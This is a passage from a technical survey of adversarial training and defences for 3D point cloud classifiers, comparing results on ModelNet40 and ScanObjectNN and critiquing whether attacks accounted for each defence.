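ModelNet40 is small, and adversarial training can act as a regulariser when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on small sets of images could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. The advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

This explanation has been partly tested on point clouds. PointMLP gained clean accuracy from a penalty that used no adversarial examples, which supports the explanation, but losses aren't consistently smaller on ScanObjectNN, an even smaller dataset.

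Saturation may be another reason the results differ. Standard networks with very different designs all score around 90% on ModelNet40, which suggests that many of the objects they misclassify are ambiguous. If most objects are either easy or ambiguous, there are few borderline ones that adversarial training could cause a network to misclassify. The image results are compatible with this, since the average loss at 8/255 rises from 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and more that resemble each other. Whether ModelNet40 lacks borderline objects is untested, but researchers could check whether the objects misclassified only after adversarial training come from easily confused pairs, such as chairs and stools.

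Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) make a different argument about sample size in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They consider two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres. With suitable noise, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one at a fixed L∞ budget takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs the square root is about 55, but the result omits constants, so it doesn't predict an exact ratio. On CIFAR-10, they found that robust accuracy was roughly 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

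The gains from training on generated images support this argument, so it is well tested on photographs. But it concerns robust accuracy and cannot explain a small loss of clean accuracy. For point clouds, it suggests that robust accuracy is low partly because there are too few distinct shapes to train on. None of the point cloud networks in the tables above were trained on generated shapes, while the best CIFAR-10 networks were trained on millions of generated images.

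### An attack that trains too little robustness

A small loss of clean accuracy is less impressive if the network has gained little robustness. When a network resists the training attack through gradient masking, training is less likely to make it discard useful features.

This explanation has been partly tested. Black-box attacks revealed masking in the adversarially trained DGCNN and PCT, so their small losses on ModelNet40 are poor evidence of a favourable trade-off. PointNet lost only 1.0 point without showing such masking, so masking can't be the whole explanation. Training DGCNN against an attack that doesn't depend on its exact gradients, and comparing its clean accuracy before and after, would complete the test.

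### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy on images

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy on images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a form of mixed-loss training. Clean and attacked images have different feature statistics, so AdvProp normalises each kind separately. At test time, the network uses only the clean statistics. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%.

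Adversarial training on images can also raise clean accuracy when the budget is very small. The ImageNet benchmark *RobustART* (2021) includes adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. This training raised the clean accuracy of transformers and of MLP-Mixers, which use simple layers instead of attention, but lowered that of convolutional networks.

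These image results are the closest counterparts to the 2026 point cloud results by Alonso and colleagues, who used a mixed loss and probably a very tight budget. PointMLP gained more than EfficientNet-B7 did, but its standard baseline was weak. The claim that mixed training can raise clean accuracy has been tested on images and partly tested on point clouds. Mixed training cannot explain why Sun, Cao and colleagues measured only small losses in clean accuracy, because they trained on perturbed objects alone.

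### Are point clouds easier to defend?

In 2019, Liu and colleagues concluded that point cloud networks are easier to defend than image networks. They ran no image experiments, so they compared their results with those others had reported. They gave three reasons: clean points are spread over a surface in a predictable way, max pooling hides many points from the attack, and a defence can delete suspicious points without destroying the shape.

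The predictable spread helps only against an attacker who ignores it. The DUP-Net defense relies on this spread to delete outliers, and an adaptive attack defeated it completely. In 2026, Alonso and colleagues added outlier removal to their adversarially trained PointNet, and its accuracy on ModelNet40 under L∞ PGD-20, at an unstated budget, rose from 21.6% to 51.0%. They don't describe an attack designed to get past the removal, so the rise is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about it.

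Max pooling gives even less protection, because a random start also moves the points that pooling hides. Pooling makes harmful perturbations harder for the attack to find, but it doesn't rule them out.

Being able to delete points gives point cloud defenses an advantage over image defenses when an attacker can change only a few points. Deletion doesn't help in the same way under an L∞ budget, because the attacker may have moved every point.

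The 2019 adversarial training results gave the claim little support even without adaptive attacks, because the adversarially trained PointNet was still almost as vulnerable to the ten-step per-point attack as the undefended one.

The claim is therefore unsupported in general, and later work has refuted the part that rests on outlier removal. A narrower version holds: adversarial training has reduced clean accuracy less on ModelNet40 than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, at the budgets customary in each field. The evidence for scanned objects is mixed. The resulting robustness can't be ranked against robustness on images until someone defines comparable budgets, for instance by measuring the perturbation at which people begin to misname photographs and shapes equally often.

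## Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training under an L∞ budget prepares a classifier for small shifts of an object's existing points. An attacker can also delete points, add new ones or rotate the whole object, and real sensors introduce noise and gaps. Training on shifts helps against these other changes mainly when a small shift could have a similar effect on the network.

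### Dropped points

In 2022, Li and colleagues used ModelNet40 to compare training on shifted points with training on dropped points. Shift training moved points in 20 steps within an L∞ budget of 0.02. Drop training deleted 100 of the 1,024 points in 20 steps, removing the five with the highest saliency at each step. Saliency estimates how much a point contributes to the correct answer.

The evaluation used four attacks on the networks. The dropping attack deletes 200 points in 40 steps. The other three are C&W-style searches with ten rounds of 100 steps and no hard budget. One shifts points, and the other two each add 512 points, one with a penalty on Chamfer distance and the other with a penalty on Hausdorff distance. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

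| Network | Training | Drop 200 | Shift | Add 512 (Chamfer) | Add 512 (Hausdorff) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Standard | 41.9% | 55.6% | 49.7% | 43.4% | 47.7% |
| PointNet | Shifts | 45.4% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| PointNet | Drops | 67.4% | 79.8% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| PointNet | Blended objects | 63.1% | 82.6% | 76.1% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| PointNet | AMS | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 77.4% |
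| DGCNN | Standard | 65.9% | 46.1% | 54.1% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| DGCNN | Shifts | 66.7% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| DGCNN | Drops | 84.7% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| DGCNN | Blended objects | 79.9% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 68.5% | 74.8% |
| DGCNN | AMS | 75.4% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% |

Shift training raised accuracy under the dropping attack by only 3.5 percentage points for PointNet and 0.8 for DGCNN, probably because a shift of 0.02 leaves every part of the object in place. The network therefore never trains on objects with missing parts, such as a chair without legs.

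Training against point dropping carried over to the shifting attack better than the reverse, raising PointNet's accuracy under that attack from 55.6% to 79.8%. A network trained on point clouds missing their most influential points has to learn from the rest, so moving a few points does less damage.

PointNet loses more accuracy than the other networks when points are dropped, because only the points that supply a maximum in its pooling layer affect its output. Sun, Nie and colleagues found the same weakness in undefended networks on ModelNet40. With 200 points dropped, PointNet's accuracy was 33.3%, while five other networks scored between 53.0% and 72.6%.

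Results depend heavily on the share of points removed. In their 2026 tests, Alonso and colleagues used a dropping attack that removes 100 of 2,048 points, about 5% instead of 20%. Their undefended networks lost at most 2.2 percentage points of accuracy to it on ModelNet40, so a defence could improve almost nothing.

### Added points

Shift training protects much better against the adding attacks in the table. It raised PointNet's accuracy from 49.7% to 85.0% when the attack penalised Chamfer distance. The attack places new points at the positions of influential original points and then moves them, while the penalty keeps them near the surface. PointNet processes each point separately, so a new point 0.02 from the surface produces the same features as an original point moved there. The original point also remains in the cloud, which further limits the damage.

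Alonso and colleagues found much smaller gains against added points. Their adversarial training raised PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 11.6% to 16.3% with 100 added points, and CurveNet's from 0.4% to 2.2%. DGCNN gained the most, rising from 25.7% to 45.3%. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, the same training lowered accuracy under this attack for three of the five networks, including PointMLP, whose accuracy fell from 24.1% to 11.2%.

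The two attacks that add points differ in how far the new points can move. Alonso and colleagues move them by gradient ascent and describe no penalty or limit on distance. A point far from the object can produce feature values that no small shift of existing points could, so training on small shifts doesn't prepare the network for it.

Their results with outlier removal suggest that the added points did end up far away. Deleting outliers before classification raised the undefended PointNet's accuracy from 11.6% to 81.3% under the adding attack, but only from 11.4% to 42.9% under L∞ PGD-20. The attack did not account for the removal step, so these figures are better evidence of where the points were than of how well the defence would hold up.

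The training perturbations also differed in size. Li and colleagues allowed every coordinate to move by up to 0.02, whereas Alonso and colleagues used an L2 bound of 0.05 that probably applied to the whole cloud. If so, the networks in the Alonso study trained on much smaller shifts.

### Shape-preserving shifts

Some attacks are designed to shift points while keeping the surface intact. The KNN attack penalises points that move away from their neighbours, GeoA3 also penalises changes in curvature, and the shape-invariant attack (SI) restricts the direction in which each point can move. HiT hides smooth deformations in complex parts of the object.

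*3D-ANC*, a defence from November 2025, reports no benefit from adversarial training against these four attacks, although L∞ training should in principle cover any such perturbation within the training budget. On ModelNet40, average accuracy under the attacks fell from 22.5% without a defence to 19.8% after adversarial training for DGCNN, and from 24.7% to 11.6% for PointNet.

The training method probably explains this result. The researchers took networks that had already finished standard training and fine-tuned them on a mixture of clean objects and examples from IFGM, an iterative attack that follows the normalised gradient. The fine-tuned networks barely resisted even IFGM itself. Against 100 steps of size 0.02, with a limit of 0.5 in an unspecified norm, PointNet kept 15.1% accuracy and DGCNN 22.7%. PCT's accuracy was 5.1%, down from 7.4% before fine-tuning. Under the KNN attack, which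 clips shifts to 0.03, the fine-tuned DGCNN kept 5.5%. Because this fine-tuning failed, the comparison is little evidence of what well-executed adversarial training can do.

Jung and colleagues report the opposite result. They trained DGCNN on clean and PGD-attacked objects from ModelNet40, and its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 51.9% under the KNN attack, from 0.9% to 81.9% under SI, from 0.0% to 84.8% under GeoA3 and from 19.7% to 72.8% under HiT. They don't state the budgets.

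These gains are probably overstated. Jung and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet scored 85.9% on clean objects and 86.0% under Perturb, a C&W-style shifting attack. An attack aimed at that network should not raise its accuracy, even slightly. They call their tests white-box, but they most likely crafted the perturbations on the undefended network and reused them on the adversarially trained one.

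Alonso and colleagues tested a version of PGD that penalises changes in the distances between neighbouring points. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of all five networks under this attack on ModelNet40, including PointNet from 32.7% to 41.9% and DGCNN from 44.0% to 71.1%. They too leave the budget unstated, but this is the better evidence that training on point shifts also improves robustness to shape-preserving shifts.

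### Shifts measured in another norm

Whether training in one norm protects against another depends partly on how the two sets of perturbations overlap. An L∞ budget of 0.05 contains every perturbation with a whole-cloud L2 length of up to 0.05, because no coordinate can change by more than the total length. The reverse inclusion is far weaker. For a cloud of 2,048 points, a whole-cloud L2 budget of ε contains every L∞ perturbation only up to:

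$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3n}}=\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{6144}}\approx 0.0006$$

This helps explain why L2 training raised PointNet's accuracy under L∞ PGD-20 by only about ten points in Alonso and colleagues' experiments. If the L2 bound applied to the whole cloud, most test perturbations lay far outside the training budget.

Protection can also carry over between norms on images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), trained for an L∞ budget of 8/255, was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 than at its training budget. Neither budget contains the other. Each image has 3,072 values, so the L∞ budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, but the L2 budget lets a single value change by 0.5, about 16 times 8/255.

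The image result is not directly comparable with the point cloud results, because it comes from training in L∞ and testing in L2, while Alonso and colleagues trained in L2 and tested in L∞. A fair comparison would train image and point cloud networks in each norm and test every network in both.

### Rotation and damaged scans

Rotating an object preserves its shape exactly but can move its points a long way. A point at distance r from the axis moves by:

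$$d=2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

Rotating a point at distance 1 from the rotation axis by 2.9 degrees can change a coordinate by 0.05, and a quarter turn moves the point by 1.41. An L∞ budget of 0.05 therefore covers only tiny rotations, and a budget large enough to cover useful ones would also let the attacker destroy the object.

*ART-Point* (2022) trains on adversarial rotations instead. The attacker controls only three angles, whereas an attack that shifts 1,024 points controls 3,072 coordinates. This training addresses the orientation problem that the two main L∞ studies left aside, but it does not prepare the network for independent shifts of individual points.

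Sensor damage also requires different training examples. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes DesenAT for clouds with noise, missing points or distorted shapes. DesenAT measures each point's influence by its Shapley value, which in game theory is a member's average contribution to a group over all the orders in which the group could form.

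For a cloud of two points, A and B, the network might give "chair" a probability of 0.1 with neither point, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. An exact calculation for 1,024 points would involve every possible subset, so any practical method has to estimate the values.

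DesenAT works as follows:

1. Train a baseline network on clean objects and compute the Shapley values of the points.
2. Remove a random share of the points, starting with those that have the highest values.
3. Apply random spatial transformations to the remaining points.
4. Retrain the network on the result, and use its output for the clean object as an additional training target.

Tian and colleagues found that removing high-value points reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. In PointNet++, adversarial training spread influence more evenly across points than standard training, which concentrated it on a few. However, their adversarial training used augmentations similar to the test corruptions, so the result doesn't show that L∞ training has the same effect.

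The DesenAT paper reports that the method improved robustness on two corruption benchmarks, ModelNet-C and PointCloud-C, without lowering clean accuracy. The corruptions in these benchmarks don't depend on the network being tested, so a network can do well on them and still fail against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses.

### Training on several kinds of change

The simplest remedy is to train against other kinds of attack as well. In 2021, Sun, Cao and colleagues trained DGCNN separately against dropped points and added points, and jigsaw pre-training made it more robust to each.

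Li and colleagues designed AMS, short for adaptive augmentation with adversarial and mix-up samples, to cover several attacks with one network. It is the scheme described with the training loop, which switches between attacked objects and blends of two objects. PointCutMix makes the blends by replacing some points of one object with points from another and mixing the labels. The network trains on blends when:

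$$\min(a_{\text{shift}},\,a_{\text{drop}})>T\cdot\bar a_{\text{clean}}$$

Here a is the network's current accuracy on shifted or dropped objects, and ā is its average clean accuracy so far in the epoch.

For example, with T = 0.5 and an average clean accuracy of 80%, the threshold is 40%. A network with 65% accuracy on objects with shifted points and 35% on objects with dropped points trains on the attacks. Once its accuracy on objects with dropped points exceeds 40%, training switches to blends. AMS leaves out added points because generating them takes too long, but DGCNN's accuracy under the Chamfer adding attack still rose from 54.1% to 85.5%.

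AMS had the highest average accuracy on both networks in the first table. On DGCNN it also had the highest worst-case accuracy, 75.4%, compared with 68.5% for blends alone. On PointNet, its accuracy under the dropping attack was 49.0%, far below the 67.4% from drop training. Raising T to 0.7, which selects the attacks more often, increased that accuracy only to 51.3%.

It is unclear why AMS does so badly against drops on PointNet. The rule reduces training on drops once the network passes the threshold, but training on blends alone still gave 63.1%. AMS was weaker against drops than training on either drops or blends alone, on both PointNet and DGCNN. Anyone who expects missing points should test AMS against drops separately before choosing it.

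Hybrid training (Ji et al., 2023) uses a fixed mixture of attacks instead of an adaptive one. It divides the objects of each class into three equal parts and applies a different attack to each part. One attack adds 200 points, another removes 300, and the third is PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.20. It then adds all the attacked objects to the training data.

Ji and colleagues' best-known accuracy figure, 83.45%, comes from a larger system that also deletes outliers and rebuilds the object's surface with a separate network. Networks averaged 79.35% with hybrid training alone and 67.06% with no defense. These averages cover eight networks and eleven attacks on ModelNet40, with budgets of 0.16 in L∞ norm for shifting points, 100 points for adding and 200 points for removing.

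Even the 79.35% is uncertain because the figures for the newer networks appear to be mixed up. For the four unaffected networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv), hybrid training raised average accuracy from 62.2% to 77.8%, and the full system reached 83.2%. The cleaning steps helped most against shape-preserving attacks. Under SI, PointNet's accuracy was 31.4% without a defence, 53.1% with hybrid training and 76.3% with the full system. Under PGD, however, the cleaning steps lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 81.4% to 72.9%.

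Jung and colleagues retrained networks on a different mixture of attacks, using KNN, HiT and point dropping on ModelNet40, and two shifting attacks and point dropping on ScanObjectNN. This hybrid training beat ordinary adversarial training under the dropping attack in all six combinations of network and dataset. Its average over all attacks was higher in only three of the six, and in one of those by just 0.1 points. Training on one kind of attack helps against that kind, but a broader mixture is not always better overall.

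### Alternatives to adversarial training

Four recent methods are designed to protect against many kinds of attack without adversarially training the classifier. PointDP and APC clean the input, while 3D-ANC and MAPR change how the classifier learns its features.

**PointDP** (2022), the diffusion-based cleaning method, adds noise for 10 of 200 possible steps, enough to disturb the perturbation while leaving most of the shape. An encoder summarises the attacked cloud in a vector that guides the reconstruction.

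Sun, Nie and colleagues attacked PointDP by approximating the gradient through the reconstruction, by changing the encoder's summary as much as possible, and by averaging gradients over the random noise. On 128 ModelNet40 objects, with 200 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.05, PointNet with PointDP kept 77.1% accuracy under the gradient approximation and 69.9% under AdvPC, a general attack. AdvPC also lowered accuracy more on three of the other five networks, so the adaptive attack may have been weaker than it could be.

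*3D-ANC* later retested PointDP on DGCNN and measured 33.2% accuracy under AdvPC, compared with 79.1% in the original evaluation. Both tests used ModelNet40, but the later one used 2,048 points, five diffusion steps and a 100-iteration AdvPC attack with a distance penalty, while the original used 1,024 points and a 200-step attack with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The settings differ too much to identify the cause of the drop, but PointDP's robustness evidently depends on them.

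Cleaning also changes the classifier's input. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* that a classifier therefore needs retraining on cleaned objects to do well. They instead update the classifier during use, treating its confident predictions on cleaned objects as labels. Training on wrong predictions can reinforce them, so the method also keeps the features of new objects close to those of clean training data.

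**APC** (April 2026) uses a small network to undo the attack. The network takes each point, its neighbours and the whole object as input, and outputs a counter-shift for every point. Jung and colleagues trained it on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, with three kinds of attack. The training loss favours correct classification, closeness to the clean cloud in Chamfer distance, and features similar to those of the clean object.

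The cleaning network has 0.2 million weights and takes 0.002 seconds per object, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense, an older method that reconstructs the surface. With it, average accuracy on ModelNet40 over eleven attacks was 84.7% for PointNet, 84.9% for PointNet++ and 83.4% for DGCNN. Training on more kinds of attack, with the total amount of data held constant, raised PointNet's average from 75.5% with one kind to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three.

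Point dropping was the hardest attack for APC on all three networks. This fits its design, because APC can move the remaining points towards a gap but cannot add new ones.

Jung and colleagues don't describe an attack that takes APC into account. Such an attack would be fairly easy to build because the cleaning network is differentiable. The attacker could handle the outlier removal that precedes it with a fixed mask at each step, as earlier researchers did for DUP-Net. Until someone runs this attack, APC's figures apply only to attackers who don't know about APC.

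**3D-ANC** replaces the classifier's final weights with one direction per class and spaces these directions as far apart as possible. For K classes, every pair has the same cosine:

$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

This puts every pair of ModelNet40's 40 classes at an angle of about 91.5 degrees. Training rotates the whole arrangement to suit the data but keeps the angles fixed. After ten epochs, a second loss pulls each object's features towards the average of its class and pushes them away from the most similar other class. The method also deletes outliers before classification.

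Average accuracy under five attacks on ModelNet40 reportedly rose from 27.2% to 80.9% for DGCNN and from 39.5% to 78.8% for PointNet. Most of PointNet's gain came from the fixed directions alone, which raised accuracy under 100-step IFGM from 1.6% to 78.5%.

A change to the last layer could have this effect by separating the classes, but it could also weaken the attack's gradients. The gradient of the method's main loss shrinks to zero as an object's features align with the direction of its class, so an attack that used this loss would have little gradient to follow. *3D-ANC* doesn't describe an attack designed for the new layer or the outlier removal, and its tests include no query-based black-box attack. Shape-preserving attacks already reduce the accuracy of DGCNN with 3D-ANC to 31.9% under GeoA3 and 28.4% under SI.

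**MAPR** (May 2026) gives the network more information about the surface and discourages unstable predictions. Alonso and colleagues add 17 values to the three coordinates of each point. One measures local curvature, and the other 16 describe the shape and point density of the surroundings at four scales. During training, the program also rotates and jitters each object slightly and applies the penalty:

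$$\frac{D\big(f(X),f(X')\big)}{\lVert\Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

D measures how much the predictions differ between the original cloud X and the altered cloud X′. Φ is the added surface values, and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the prediction changes but the surface values hardly do.

On ModelNet40, MAPR had a higher average accuracy over eight attacks than adversarial training on four of the five networks. On PointMLP, MAPR averaged 72.6%, compared with 56.6% for adversarial training. The exception was DGCNN, where MAPR averaged 65.7% and adversarial training 66.0%. The adversarial training was probably mild, so a larger training budget might have changed the ranking.

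On PointMLP, neither the surface values nor the penalty alone improved on standard training under L∞ PGD-20, but together they raised accuracy from 10.8% to 55.8%. A stronger test is needed to tell whether the two parts complement each other or together hide useful gradients from the attack.

Results from transferred attacks make the second possibility more plausible. With MAPR, perturbations built from the gradients of several other networks did more damage than direct L∞ PGD-20 on all five networks. After adversarial training, they did so on only three. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, although unstated budgets or additional steps could explain the difference. Alonso and colleagues don't say whether the direct attack passed gradients through the calculation of the surface values, and they describe no adaptive attack.

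| Method | Did the attack account for the whole defence? |
|---|---|
| AMS | Yes, since there is no cleaning step, but without a query-based black-box check |
| Hybrid training and the full system | No, all perturbations came from a substitute PointNet |
| PointDP | Yes, on 128 objects |
| APC | No such attack described |
| 3D-ANC | No such attack described |
| MAPR | No such attack described |

### Average and worst-case accuracy

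For most of these methods, the main reported result is average accuracy over many attacks, which depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the defence. Alonso and colleagues' undefended PointNet averaged 37.9% on ModelNet40, although the strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. The dropping attack and L2 PGD hardly affected it and contributed 21 of the 37.9 points. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average without making the network more robust.

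Ranking defenses by average accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by worst-case accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, PointNet averaged 75.5% after shift training and 74.5% after drop training. But dropping points reduced the shift-trained network's accuracy to 45.4%, while no attack in the set took the drop-trained network below 67.4%.

None of these methods comes with a figure for the objects that survive every attack, but the separate accuracies set limits on it. If a₁, …, aₘ are the accuracies under m attacks on the same objects, the share A that survives all of them satisfies:

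$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i)\ \le\ A\ \le\ \min_i a_i$$

For PointNet with AMS, worst-case accuracy over the four attacks is between 9.8% and 49.0%, although the average is 77.4%. For DGCNN with AMS, it is between 35.6% and 75.4%. Researchers could replace these ranges with exact figures, without extra computation, by recording which objects each model still classifies correctly under each attack.
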